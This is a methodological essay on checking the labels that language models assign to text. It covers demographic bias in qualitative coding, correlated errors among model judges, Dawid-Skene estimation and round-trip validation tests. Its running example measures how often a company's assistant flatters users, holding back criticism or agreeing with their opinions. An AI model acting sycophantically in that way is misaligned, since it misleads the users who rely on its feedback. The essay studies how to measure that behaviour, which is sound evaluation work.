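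A small weight can also be misleading. The company's definition of sycophancy requires a user opinion, but if every conversation in the sample contains one, the answer to the question about user opinions never varies, and its weight will be zero or arbitrary.

Pita accepts that grain calibration can't show that the theory is correct, and that a mistaken theory will produce a faithful measure of the wrong construct. The company has this problem. Its original rule splits neatly into two questions, whether the user stated an opinion and whether the reply agreed with it. The model could answer both correctly, quote the relevant words and combine the answers by an explicit rule, and still mark the vaccine reply as sycophantic.

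The paper reports no new data and leaves a full demonstration to a later paper. Pita does cite a finding that splitting the speed-dating task roughly doubled the variance that a model's predictions explained. That is a good reason to try splitting a task, but better predictions don't prove that the model used the right components.

### Errors that follow the people in the data

Wrong labels do more damage when they are more common for some people than for others. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, studied 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh and their Bangladeshi hosts about hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists developed categories by closely reading some of the transcripts and labelled 789 interviews by hand. The categories included religious aspirations, low educational ambition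 and awareness of how to achieve a goal.

Ashwin and colleagues gave ChatGPT (a 2023 version) and two of Meta's Llama 2 models instructions for 19 categories, with four worked examples for each. They also trained small classifiers on the sociologists' labels. ChatGPT did best of the three language models and matched 90.9% of the sociologists' labels, but many categories were rare, so high accuracy was easy. Its average F1 was 0.41, compared with 0.54 for the classifiers. It also used some categories far too often. Secular aspirations appeared about 1.2 times as often as religious ones in the sociologists' labels, but about three times as often in ChatGPT's.

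The researchers then tested whether facts about the people interviewed, such as refugee status, education, income and the sex of the eldest child, could predict the errors. These facts predicted ChatGPT's errors in ten of the 19 categories at the 5% significance level, and six of those results also passed a stricter threshold that accounts for running 19 tests. They predicted the classifiers' errors in only one category, and that result also passed the stricter threshold.

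ChatGPT's errors changed the findings on low educational ambition. In the sociologists' labels, refugees expressed low ambition more often than hosts did, and parents of sons did not clearly differ from parents of daughters. In ChatGPT's labels, refugees and hosts did not clearly differ, but parents expressed low ambition significantly more often for sons than for daughters.

The comparison may unfairly favor the classifiers. The bias tests covered 667 interviews, but the researchers held out only 200 for testing, so many of the 667 were probably in the classifiers' training data. The classifiers were also trained on labels from the same sociologists who supplied the reference labels. If those sociologists had consistently misjudged refugees, the classifiers would have reproduced the error and the tests would not have detected it. ChatGPT has improved a great deal since 2023, and a current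 model would probably make fewer errors, but those errors could still fall mainly on one group.

It's also unclear whether the instructions or the models were at fault. The sociologists had read the interviews closely, and a page of instructions may not have captured everything they understood by a category. Ashwin and colleagues suspect that the models' labels reflected preconceptions from training data in which refugees like these rarely appear. Translation may also have contributed, since the interviews in Rohingya were transcribed into Bengali before a program translated them into English. Someone could check by applying the written instructions by hand, as the company did with its 100 disputed replies.

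In the 2025 journal version, Ashwin and colleagues conclude that training a small classifier may be better than using a language model, because researchers need expert labels anyway to check for this kind of bias. This is sensible for a project that can label hundreds of interviews, but a researcher with only enough labels for a check may not have enough to train a good classifier.

### Accurate labels and a wrong comparison

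The company can have the same problem even if overall accuracy is high. Suppose half of its 1,000 replies answer factual questions, where users who voice an opinion are usually right, and the other half give feedback on users' own work, where the assistant often holds back criticism. Most of the false alarms will then be among the factual questions, and most of the missed cases among the feedback.

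| | Factual questions | Feedback | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Sycophantic, according to readers | 25 (5%) | 75 (15%) | 100 (10%) |
| Marked by the model | 70 (14%) | 50 (10%) | 120 (12%) |
| False alarms | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Missed cases | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 89% | 91% | 90% |

The assistant is three times as sycophantic when it gives feedback as when it answers factual questions, but the labels make the factual answers look like the bigger problem. The company wouldn't have noticed this by checking accuracy separately for each group, because accuracy is about the same in both. It wouldn't have noticed from the overall rate either, which is only two percentage points too high because most of the false alarms and missed cases cancel out.

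Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, sets out the general formula, which epidemiologists have long used for medical tests. In each group, let p be the true rate, α the share of negative cases that the labels wrongly mark and β the share of positive cases that they miss. The labels then overstate the group's rate by

b = α(1 − p) − βp

and the measured difference between two groups is wrong by the difference between their values of b. For the factual questions, b is (50 − 5)/500, or +9 percentage points. For feedback it is (10 − 35)/500, or −5 points. The comparison is therefore off by 14 points, which turns a true difference of +10 into −4.

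Equal error rates in both groups would only partly solve the problem. The measured difference would be the true difference multiplied by 1 − α − β. Across the whole sample, the model wrongly marked 60 of 900 negative replies as positive (6.7%) and missed 40 of 100 positive ones (40%). With those rates in both groups, the true gap of 10 points would appear as about 5.3, although the company would at least know which group was worse.

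Crayton looked for such distortions in a study of how models respond to pressure. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, and then received prompts that pushed them in different ways. An automatic scorer labelled whether each reply made an unsupported claim. In a check of 288 replies, the scorer's overall F1 was 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. With only 48 replies per prompt, these differences could have been due to chance.

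A second check used 300 matched cases. With the automatic scorer's labels, a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 percentage points more unsupported claims than a neutral one. With labels from a separate language model, which Crayton used as the reference, the difference was only 2.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Two other comparisons had the same direction under both sets of labels. The study shows that a finding can depend on which automatic labels a researcher uses, but it does not show which labels were right, because the reference was also a language model.

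In one of Crayton's comparisons, the rule itself was faulty. It counted a detailed answer as giving in to pressure, but the prompt allowed the model to answer as if the invented thing existed, so the model may simply have been following instructions. Crayton set the comparison aside because correcting scoring errors could not fix this problem.

When a comparison measures the intended construct, Crayton recommends labelling matched cases from both groups and checking the difference directly. Correcting for each group's error rates takes a lot of data. With 48 replies per prompt, one corrected difference had an uncertainty range from −14.6 to +19.7 points. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in false-positive rates would take about 292 negative cases per group. The company would need readers to judge that many replies for sycophancy itself, rather than by the company's rule.

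## What agreement between different models shows

Reading hundreds of replies for sycophancy is slow and expensive, so researchers often check a model's labels by having a second model, or several, label the same texts. The second model usually comes from another developer and presumably makes different mistakes. If it makes the same mistakes, the two models will agree even when their labels are wrong.

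### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose the company gives its prompt rule to a model from another developer, and the two models agree on 97% of replies. Let v be the construct accuracy of each model, and assume that it's the same for both. If their errors are independent, both are right with probability v² and both are wrong with probability (1 − v)², so

v² + (1 − v)² = 0.97

The solutions are about 0.985 and 0.015. If the models do better than chance, each must be about 98.5% accurate. The company therefore seems to have measured accuracy without paying any readers.

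That result depends on the errors being independent. Let e be each model's error rate and ρ the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both models always err on the same replies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models are wrong together. With equal error rates, it becomes

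share both get wrong = e² + ρe(1 − e)

The models disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on a share 2e(1 − e)(1 − ρ) of replies. Setting this to 0.03 shows which accuracies fit an agreement of 97%:

| Correlation between errors | Accuracy of each model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.5% |
| 0.4 | 97.4% |
| 0.6 | 96.1% |
| 0.8 | 91.8% |
| 0.9 | 81.6% |
| 0.94 | 50% |

Independence gives almost exactly the highest accuracy that the agreement allows.

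A moderate correlation between the models' errors does little harm here, but the correlation depends on the texts and the rule as well as on the models. A faulty rule raises the correlation because both models make the same mistakes when they follow the rule. If both models are 90% accurate, as the readers found for the first one, 97% agreement means that ρ is about 0.83 and that both are wrong about the same 85 of 1,000 replies.

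### Whether models share their errors

Models from different developers often share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one set of questions and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, and this was more common among the more accurate models. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions a question whose key lists option B, although all four models in the comparison chose D.

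*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a better reference, the majority label from 100 people for each item. Nine models from seven developers labelled 1,000 sentence pairs, deciding whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted a model as wrong when it differed from the majority. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, only about 0.02% would have been wrong.

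Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so the majority view isn't always the right answer. But the errors were strongly correlated on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and the correlation was 0.44 on a different task with fixed right answers.

Kohli converts the correlation into an effective number of independent votes, using a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

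where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. For this panel the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. However many similar judges joined the panel, the number could never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other collections the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points, though finding the best judge takes human labels.

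Choosing models from different developers gives limited protection against shared errors. The three most strongly correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from different developers, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families on true and false claims. For this comparison, they took each verdict from a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share was 8.4% for pairs within a family and 8.9% for pairs across families. Their formula shows why: two inaccurate models will often be wrong together even if their errors are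 unrelated. When a company chooses a second model, its accuracy therefore matters at least as much as its developer.

*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) gives an example of how models come to share an error. Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged a pitch deck for a company that would sell school tutoring in China. Claude gave it 9.3 out of 10 and Gemini gave it 9.9, praising its tone and formatting, but neither evaluation accounted for China's 2021 ban on such businesses. When the judges had to write down relevant knowledge before scoring, Claude's score fell to 6.5, but Gemini's did not change.

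Song and colleagues also found that agreement fell sharply, to a correlation of about 0.24, when each judge wrote its own scoring criteria. Giving the judges the same headings, without any content, restored 62% of the total agreement. The drop shows that some of the agreement between models comes from the instructions they share. It doesn't prove that their earlier agreement was shallow, because judges that score different things should agree less.

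A better way of combining scores can't fully make up for shared errors. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) show in *ROPOLL* that one badly biased judge can pull a panel's average far from the truth. They replace the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' scores. It can withstand failures by fewer than half of the judges. But failures in their panels had a correlation of 0.45 to 0.53, and the median also fails if most of the judges fail together.

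### Two published checks

Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, used a second model to check their test labels. They were studying Laya, a small model that answers multiple-choice questions such as whether a customer's message is about billing or a technical fault. They had no human labels, so they asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B to write messages that fit each answer. They also had Qwen label the messages without seeing the intended answers, and discarded any message whose label didn't match. Google's gemma4-31b then labelled the test items without seeing Qwen's labels. The two models agreed on 97.3% of a set of 224 items and on 94.4% to 99.1% of four other sets.

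Khan and L fairly conclude that the labels are not specific to Qwen. The agreement is weaker evidence that the labels are right, partly because the filter had removed difficult messages. For the urgency category, it removed more than half. Both models also used prompts in the same format, so a badly described option could have misled both.

The paper also reports the same 97.3% as Gemma's accuracy, beside 91.1% for a retrained version of Laya. Calling it accuracy assumes the labels are right, so the same comparison can't also be evidence that they are. Khan and L acknowledge that their test sets measure agreement with Qwen, and call a replication with human labels the most important next step. Their main finding doesn't depend on correct labels, because it only counts how often a model's answer changes when the options are reordered. The original model's answer changed on 25.8% of questions,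 and the retrained model's on 7.2%.

In the second case, the two models had seen the same answers. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) studies what models do when a tool contradicts what they remember. For an additional test, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol checked 981 questions from an outside collection for defects. They agreed on 966 (98.5%), but the file they worked from also contained labels that people had given earlier.

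Varlamov and colleagues found strong evidence that the models had repeated those labels. People had inspected 294 randomly chosen questions and confirmed that 15 were defective because they had more than one right answer. At that rate, about 35 of the other 687 should also have been defective. One model flagged only the 15 known defects, and the other flagged those and one more. In a later run without the human labels, a model found only six of the 15. Varlamov and colleagues therefore used only the questions that people had verified. They discovered the problem by comparing inspected with uninspected questions, which they would have had no reason to do from the agreement figure alone.

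### Estimating accuracy without reference labels

Statisticians can estimate error rates even when nobody knows the right answers. The best-known method comes from Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). To use it, the company would assume that each reply has a hidden true label and that a share π of replies are sycophantic. Model j marks a sycophantic reply with probability s_j, its sensitivity (also called recall), and leaves any other reply unmarked with probability c_j, its specificity.

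The method also assumes conditional independence: among replies with the same true label, one model's label gives no information about another's. The probability that three models all mark a reply is then

πs₁s₂s₃ + (1 − π)(1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)(1 − c₃)

and each of the other seven patterns of labels has a similar formula. A program starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each model's error rates. It then uses those rates to revise the guess, and repeats the two steps until the numbers settle.

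Three models are enough because their eight patterns have frequencies that add up to one, which gives seven independent facts for seven unknowns (π and two rates for each model). Two models give only three facts for five unknowns. In 1980 Hui and Walter showed that two medical tests can be enough if they are used on two populations with different disease rates. Each population supplies three facts, so there are six facts for six unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and two disease rates). The method assumes conditional independence and that each test has the same error rates in both populations. Swapping the "ill" and "healthy" labels fits the data equally well, so researchers must also assume that the tests do better than chance.

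*Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (2022) applies Hui and Walter's method to classifiers. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) suggests dividing the data statistically when there is only one population, but a classifier's error rates may differ between the two parts.

These methods rely on conditional independence to estimate accuracy from agreement. They assume that the true label is the only thing that makes models agree more than chance would, so the true label can be inferred from the pattern of agreement. If a shared misreading also makes the models agree, the methods can return that misreading as the true label.

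Suppose three models label replies by the company's rule and each misapplies it on a random 1.5% of them, so that any two agree on 97%. As in the earlier sample, 120 of 1,000 replies fit the rule, including 60 of the 100 sycophantic ones. With enough data, Dawid and Skene's method would give the estimates in the middle column.

| | Estimated | True |
|---|---|---|
| Share of replies that are sycophantic | 12% | 10% |
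| Each model's sensitivity | 98.5% | 59.7% |
| Each model's specificity | 98.5% | 92.0% |
| Each model's accuracy | 98.5% | 88.8% |

The method has correctly estimated how many replies agree with the user's opinion and how well the models detect that agreement. The models' errors in applying the rule are independent among replies that fit it and among those that don't, so the data match the method's assumptions and no test of fit would reveal a problem. Adding more models would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong as an estimate of the intended construct.

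Hui and Walter's method would fail in the same way if the company used factual questions and feedback as its two populations. It would return 14% and 10%, the shares that fit the rule, instead of the true rates of sycophancy, 5% and 15%.

On real data the results are mixed. In Kohli's main test, Dawid and Skene's method labeled 70.7% of items correctly, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. On another collection, it beat the majority vote by 0.8 points. Gorbett and colleagues used the method to estimate an upper limit on how often two models would accept the same false claim. On film reviews, the measured rate was above this limit for most pairs of models.

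### What remains without independence

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) show in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that if the models' errors may be related in any way, a panel's labels put no limits on how common the construct is without further restrictions. Sycophantic and ordinary replies could receive each pattern of labels equally often. The labels would then be unrelated to sycophancy, and any rate from 0 to 100% would fit the data. Assuming that sycophantic replies get at least as many positive labels as others doesn't narrow this range, because the two groups could still get equally many.

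Nobody seriously thinks that a good model's labels are unrelated to sycophancy. But as with a single model's labels, the reason for confidence has to come from outside the panel, and Chen and colleagues show how to use such evidence. If a model marks a share m of all replies, and readers have shown that its sensitivity is at least a and its specificity at least b, the true rate θ must satisfy

(m + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ m/a

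With m = 0.12, a = 0.60 and b = 0.93, the true rate is between about 5% and 20%. The range is wide, but it holds no matter how closely the models' errors are related.

Recent methods for language-model judges relax some of Dawid and Skene's assumptions. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) allows one model's repeated judgments to be correlated. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) allows for dependence between judges, for instance because they had the same prompt. Sorting items into a few hidden classes also works badly if quality varies continuously, a problem that *AGORA* (2026) addresses. Such methods can help when some judges share errors that others don't make. If every judge makes the same error, they can't distinguish it from the truth using the labels alone.

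Some studies use human labels to provide information that agreement between models doesn't. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) ran Dawid and Skene's method on only two models, assumed they were independent, and started the estimates from 400 human labels. Two models alone don't provide enough information, so the result depends heavily on those labels and on the study's other starting assumptions. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), adjusting model judges to one set of human-labelled data worked as well as the best panel. With five sets, the largest error was 1.2%, about half that of the best panel.

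### When the human labels are noisy too

Human labels also contain errors. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025), from Southern Methodist University, treats people and models as two noisy measures of the same construct. It studies 10,489 television advertisements, and one of the questions is whether an advertisement tells a story. Two human coders rarely agree fully on this. If the human labels are noisy, using them to correct an effect estimated from a model's labels moves the estimate towards a value that is too small, and labelling more advertisements doesn't help.

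Suppose the company rates sycophancy on a scale, and each extra point of true sycophancy leads users to make 10 more visits a year. Let H₁ = T + u₁ be a reader's rating, where T is the true level and u₁ is random error. If T accounts for 60% of the variation in H₁, regressing visits on H₁ will give an effect of about 6 visits per point. Correcting the model's result to match the reader's would also give about 6.

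A second rater, with ratings H₂ = T + u₂, can solve this. The company divides the covariance between H₂ and visits (how far the two vary together) by the covariance between H₂ and H₁:

effect = Cov(H₂, visits) / Cov(H₂, H₁)

Only T connects the two raters, so their separate errors drop out and the result is 10. Economists call H₂ an instrumental variable. (Yes-or-no labels need a further adjustment, because an error on a true "yes" can only go one way.)

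The second rater's ratings must depend on the construct and cover replies for which the company also knows the number of visits. The second rater's errors must be unrelated to the first rater's. If the two raters shared three quarters of their error variance, the estimate would be only about 6.7. The second rater's errors must also be unrelated to anything else that affects visits. If the second rater mistakes warmth for sycophancy, and warm replies bring users back, the estimated effect of sycophancy will include an effect of warmth.

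A second language model working from the same rule would probably make errors related to the first model's. Two people trained with the same faulty guidelines could also make related errors, and their common misreading would be mistaken for T.

### What a second model can catch

A second model is most useful when it disagrees with the first. *Reliability check on my own dataset's annotation layer*, an August 2026 forum post by leventbulut, describes having five automatic labellers use the same definition to decide whether each of 100 scenes from Turkish stories turned an abstract state into a concrete physical detail. Grok marked none of the scenes, Gemini 2.5 one, ChatGPT 5.5 40, a rule-based program 72 and Claude Fable 5 78, while a human volunteer marked nine.

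Grok and Claude disagreed on 78 scenes, so their average accuracy can't be above 61%, whatever the right answers are. With only one human rater, leventbulut couldn't tell whether the models applied the definition badly or the definition was too vague for anyone to apply consistently. Either way, the labels weren't ready to use, and comparing two runs of Claude might not have revealed that.

Even some shared errors can be detected without human labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models pairs of opposite claims, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two." If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, the researchers used this check to catch between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the collection. The check missed the rest because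 at least one model consistently accepted the false claim and rejected the true one.

The company can therefore use a second model to find labels that reflect one model's peculiarities, and send the replies the models disagree on to its readers. This comparison won't catch a misreading that both models share, or a bad rule that both were given. The company can check for a bad rule by giving the second model the company's definition of sycophancy in place of the rule, along with the assistant's answer to the same question without the user's opinion. The two models should then disagree about the vaccine reply.

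## Reconstructing the text from its label

Two models that share a misreading will agree with each other, so *Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026) checks labels against the text itself, which neither model wrote. A model labels a text and then writes new texts from that label. The label passes if the new texts resemble the original. Hansen designed the method for cases with no reliable benchmark and argues that it avoids circular reasoning.

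### How the test works

Let y be a text with a true label β. The model and its labelling prompt form a function f⁻¹, which assigns the label β̂ = f⁻¹(y). The model and a writing prompt form a function f, which turns a label into a new text, ŷ = f(β̂). Hansen compares this to regression, where a statistician judges an estimate partly by how well the fitted values match the data.

The method has two preconditions:

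- **Label recovery.** When the model labels a text that it wrote for a given label, it should return that label, so f⁻¹(f(β)) = β. Hansen calls this annotation backtranslation and requires a success rate of at least 90%.
- **Separation.** Texts that the model writes for different labels should differ in meaning. Otherwise a wrong label could pass because its texts resemble the original anyway.

To measure resemblance, an embedding model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The test statistic is the average similarity between the original and N texts written from its label:

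τ = (1/N) Σ cos(y, f(β̂)ᵢ)

The threshold comes from a bootstrap, which simulates the values τ would take if the label were right. The model writes one more text from the label to stand in for the original, and a program calculates that text's average similarity to a batch of N texts written from the same label. After many repetitions, the 5th percentile of these averages is the threshold. A label fails if the original's average similarity to the generated texts is below this threshold, which about 95% of the stand-ins exceed.

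### A passage from a bank's annual report

Hansen's first example is a passage from JPMorgan Chase's 10-K, the annual report that American companies file with their regulator, about how falling oil prices or property values, among other things, could hurt the bank's clients. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled it negative. The writing prompt asked for negative passages from a bank's 10-K about how market conditions may affect clients, written in the passive voice and about 90 words long. The model labelled all 100 of the resulting passages negative, so label recovery was 100%.

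| Texts compared | Average similarity | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Original and negative texts | 0.623 | At least 0.620 |
| Negative texts and neutral texts | 0.596 | At most 0.621 |
| Negative texts and positive texts | 0.577 | At most 0.600 |

The label passed by 0.003. Even negative and positive texts, which should differ most, had a similarity of 0.577, less than 0.05 below the figure for the original. Most of the similarity must therefore come from what all the texts have in common, such as the subject, the length and the style of a bank report. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (Vera Pichardo, 2026) describes the same problem with survey answers, where similarities typically span only 0.05 to 0.10, even between statements of opposite sentiment.

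The most direct test of the label would be to check whether the original is more similar to negative texts than to neutral or positive ones. Hansen doesn't report that comparison. The last two rows of the table compare generated texts only with each other.

The separation test's threshold is also flawed. To set it, the model repeatedly writes new batches for the other label, and a program measures each batch's similarity to the same negative texts. The test passes if the first batch's similarity is no higher than the 95th percentile of these repeats. But the first batch and the repeats come from the same prompt, so the test will pass about 95% of the time even if the model ignores the label and writes the same kind of text for both labels. All 55 separation tests in the paper's tables passed.

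A better check compares the threshold for the original with the similarity between texts written for different labels. For a passage from a Bank of America earnings call, which the model labelled positive, the threshold was 0.609. Neutral texts had an average similarity of 0.626 to the positive ones, the same score as the real passage, so a typical neutral text mislabelled as positive would have passed. For a Reddit comment about mortgage rates, the threshold was 0.575 and the comment scored 0.580, while texts written for the other labels averaged about 0.61.

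### Results on other passages

Hansen tried six labelling tasks on five passages, which included a news article and a speech by a Federal Reserve governor. Of the 30 labels, 21 passed. All five labels passed for simple sentiment, four for whether a passage looks to the past, present or future, and only two for whether it is clear or vague. Three smaller or older models each produced passing labels for simple sentiment on three of the five passages.

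The test rejected a label that Hansen considered wrong, which was that the 10-K passage discussed investments. The statistic was 0.545, below the threshold of 0.590. But the test also rejected the correct label that the earnings call discussed technological developments. Every label that passed looked appropriate to Hansen, who concludes that the test is conservative.

Some rejections may have had little to do with the label. The printed writing prompt for the clarity of the 10-K passage asks how the bank's business model and technology affected its income, but the passage is about clients exposed to market conditions. If Hansen used the prompt as printed, this mismatch could explain why the label failed, at 0.550 against 0.599.

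### The Financial Phrasebank

The full-scale application uses the Financial Phrasebank, a collection of about 5,000 sentences from financial news. Five to eight people, mostly master's students in business subjects, had labelled each sentence as positive, neutral or negative, judging whether the news might affect the company's share price. Hansen drew 100 sentences on which all the annotators agreed and 100 on which only 50% to 66% did, then excluded those that failed a precondition.

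| | Full human agreement | 50% to 66% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences remaining | 84 | 82 |
| Model's label passed the test | 82% | 68% |
| Model's label matched the human label | 92% | 65% |

The second group appears harder on both the test and the human labels, but the difference is smaller on the test. If the excluded sentences counted as failures, only 69 of the original 100 sentences in the first group and 56 of the 100 in the second would have passed.

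The model's label differed from the human label on seven sentences in the first group and 29 in the second. In all 36 cases, the human label was neutral and the model's was positive or negative. The model's label passed the test in 21 of them. Hansen takes these as evidence that the model can capture economic meaning that people miss. In one example, a company expected restructuring costs of about €30 million. The annotators unanimously labeled this neutral and the model labeled it negative, which is a reasonable reading.

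But the test hardly distinguishes these cases from the ones where people agreed with the model. The counts below combine both groups.

| Model's label | Passed when the human label matched | Passed when the human label was neutral instead |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 31 of 50 (62%) | 16 of 31 (52%) |
| Negative | 24 of 27 (89%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| Neutral | 49 of 53 (92%) | None to test |

A positive label was only slightly more likely to pass when people agreed with it, and the disputed negative labels all passed. Either the model was right about most of the disputed sentences or the test doesn't distinguish right labels from wrong ones. The second explanation is plausible because the writing prompt included the original sentence and asked for sentences similar in style and topic, though not necessarily in sentiment. Hansen relies on the separation test to stop the new sentences from depending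 too much on the original, but that test would usually pass anyway.

Hansen says that these sentences have no ground truth, so the choice between the two standards depends on how a researcher defines truth. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) similarly points out that when a model and a person disagree, either may be wrong, or the text may allow both readings. For the Phrasebank, though, share prices provide evidence outside both sets of labels, because the annotators were judging possible effects on those prices. A researcher could check whether the shares moved after the disputed news came out, but 36 sentences would be too few because share prices move for many other reasons.

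### One misreading in both jobs

Hansen acknowledges one kind of error that the method can't detect. If the model swaps positive and negative both when it labels texts and when it writes new ones from those labels, the errors cancel, and the new texts resemble the originals even though every label is wrong. Hansen considers this highly unlikely because the errors would have to be systematic and offset each other perfectly.

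The same model labels the text and writes new text from the label, so one misunderstanding of the label can cause matching errors in both tasks, which would be a strange coincidence if the errors had separate causes. A modern model is unlikely to swap "positive" and "negative" completely, but a less obvious misreading can also produce matching errors.

In the running example, suppose the labelling model takes "sycophantic" to mean "agrees with the user", because of the company's rule or its own reading of the word. The company runs the test on the vaccine reply.

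1. The model labels the reply sycophantic because it agrees with the user.
2. Asked for 100 sycophantic replies to users with opinions about vaccines, the model writes 100 that agree and then labels them all sycophantic, so label recovery is perfect.
3. When the company asks for replies that aren't sycophantic, the model writes ones that disagree or take no side. They differ from the first batch, as separation requires.
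4. The vaccine reply resembles the first batch, so its label passes.

The label is still wrong by the company's definition, and the correct label would probably be worse for reconstructing the text. Under this misreading, the model's "not sycophantic" texts disagree with the user or take no side, so the vaccine reply would be unlike them.

A model that interpreted the company's definition correctly could even fail the test. Under that definition, a reply can agree with the user without being sycophantic, and the model might write such replies for the "not sycophantic" label. But sycophantic and genuine agreement can read the same, so the model couldn't reliably recover its own labels. A model with a cruder reading of the definition would then score higher.

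Better prompts don't solve this problem. Hansen recommends defining the concept in both prompts, and defining "clarity" this way raised label recovery on the 10-K passage from 65% to 100%, but high recovery doesn't help if the definition is faulty.

Hansen also says that a language model uses the same parameters and learned representations to label texts and to write them. If so, a misreading in one task is likely to appear in the other. Hansen makes the point in reply to a different objection, which is that critics might call it unfair to demand that a labelling model also write texts, since a good judge of comedy need not be able to write jokes. It is a fair reply to that objection.

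### Evidence from other round trips

A model can recognise its own examples of a concept and still misapply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) had models write examples and non-examples of 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, then asked the same models to classify them. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself on about 2% of its own texts. Yet it misclassified roughly 24% of other examples, which people had labelled, even though it had defined the concepts correctly. Its own examples may have been easier, but either way, high label recovery didn't mean that it classified other texts well.

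GPT-4o contradicted itself on about 32% of its own texts, so checks of this kind can detect a model that has no stable reading. Mancoridis and colleagues describe a related test in which a model grades its own answers. They say this test gives only a lower bound on the model's failures, because the model may accept a wrong answer.

Translators have long known that errors can offset each other when they check a translation by translating it back into the original language. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, found that this check poorly predicted the quality of the free online translation systems of the time. In *Quality Estimation Using Round-trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings* (2021), cosine similarity between the original and returned sentences had a correlation of only 0.07 with human ratings, partly because a system sometimes copied a sentence without translating it, and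 the copy returned intact.

Moriakov (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, proves a related result for programs that learn, without matched pairs, to convert one kind of image into another and back. Many different conversions can satisfy the training goal equally well, and some are useless for the intended task.

Training can hide errors in a round trip. Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, planted mistakes in translated manuals for farm machinery, such as changing "must" to "should", and had a small language model translate them back into English. After the model was trained on other manuals from the same manufacturer, its translation scores rose, but its output hid many mistakes that the untrained version had left visible, because it had learned what such manuals usually say. A separately trained checker that compared the English with the translation caught most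 of the planted mistakes.

Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) provide the best evidence for round trips in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*. They ranked six model variants by how well passages survived translation into another language and back. The ranking had a 0.94 correlation with users' ratings on LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers. This agreement with users' ratings is a good reason to use round trips to rank translation systems. But a translation has to keep the whole meaning of a passage, while a label such as "negative" keeps very little of it, so using round trips for labels would need its own outside comparison.

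### When a model rates its own survey answers

Vera Pichardo studied circularity in synthetic surveys, in which a model writes an answer as a respondent and then rates it on a scale from 1 to 5. In a setup similar to Hansen's test of label recovery, Pichardo had Claude Haiku 4.5 write 345 answers, each with an intended rating, and then rate them. The model's ratings matched the intended ones 73% of the time and were never off by more than one point.

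Claude's ratings of its own answers averaged 0.23 points below the intended ones, with no sign of leniency. GPT-4o rated the same answers and matched the intended rating 75% of the time and Claude's rating 86% of the time. The pattern was therefore not limited to a model rating its own writing, and switching to a second model would not have removed it.

Vera Pichardo compared these ratings with a method that embeds each answer and finds which of five sample statements it most resembles. This method doesn't ask a language model for a rating, but it matched the intended rating only 50% of the time, and its errors had about four times the variance of Claude's. The narrow spread of the models' errors could reflect greater accuracy, though Vera Pichardo interprets it as artificial precision. On 69 answers written by a person, Claude matched one researcher's ratings 87% of the time, and the embedding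 method matched them 65% of the time. Embeddings are more independent of the labelling model but less sensitive to what the scale measures. This lower sensitivity is also a reason to distrust small differences in Hansen's similarity scores.

### Logical consistency

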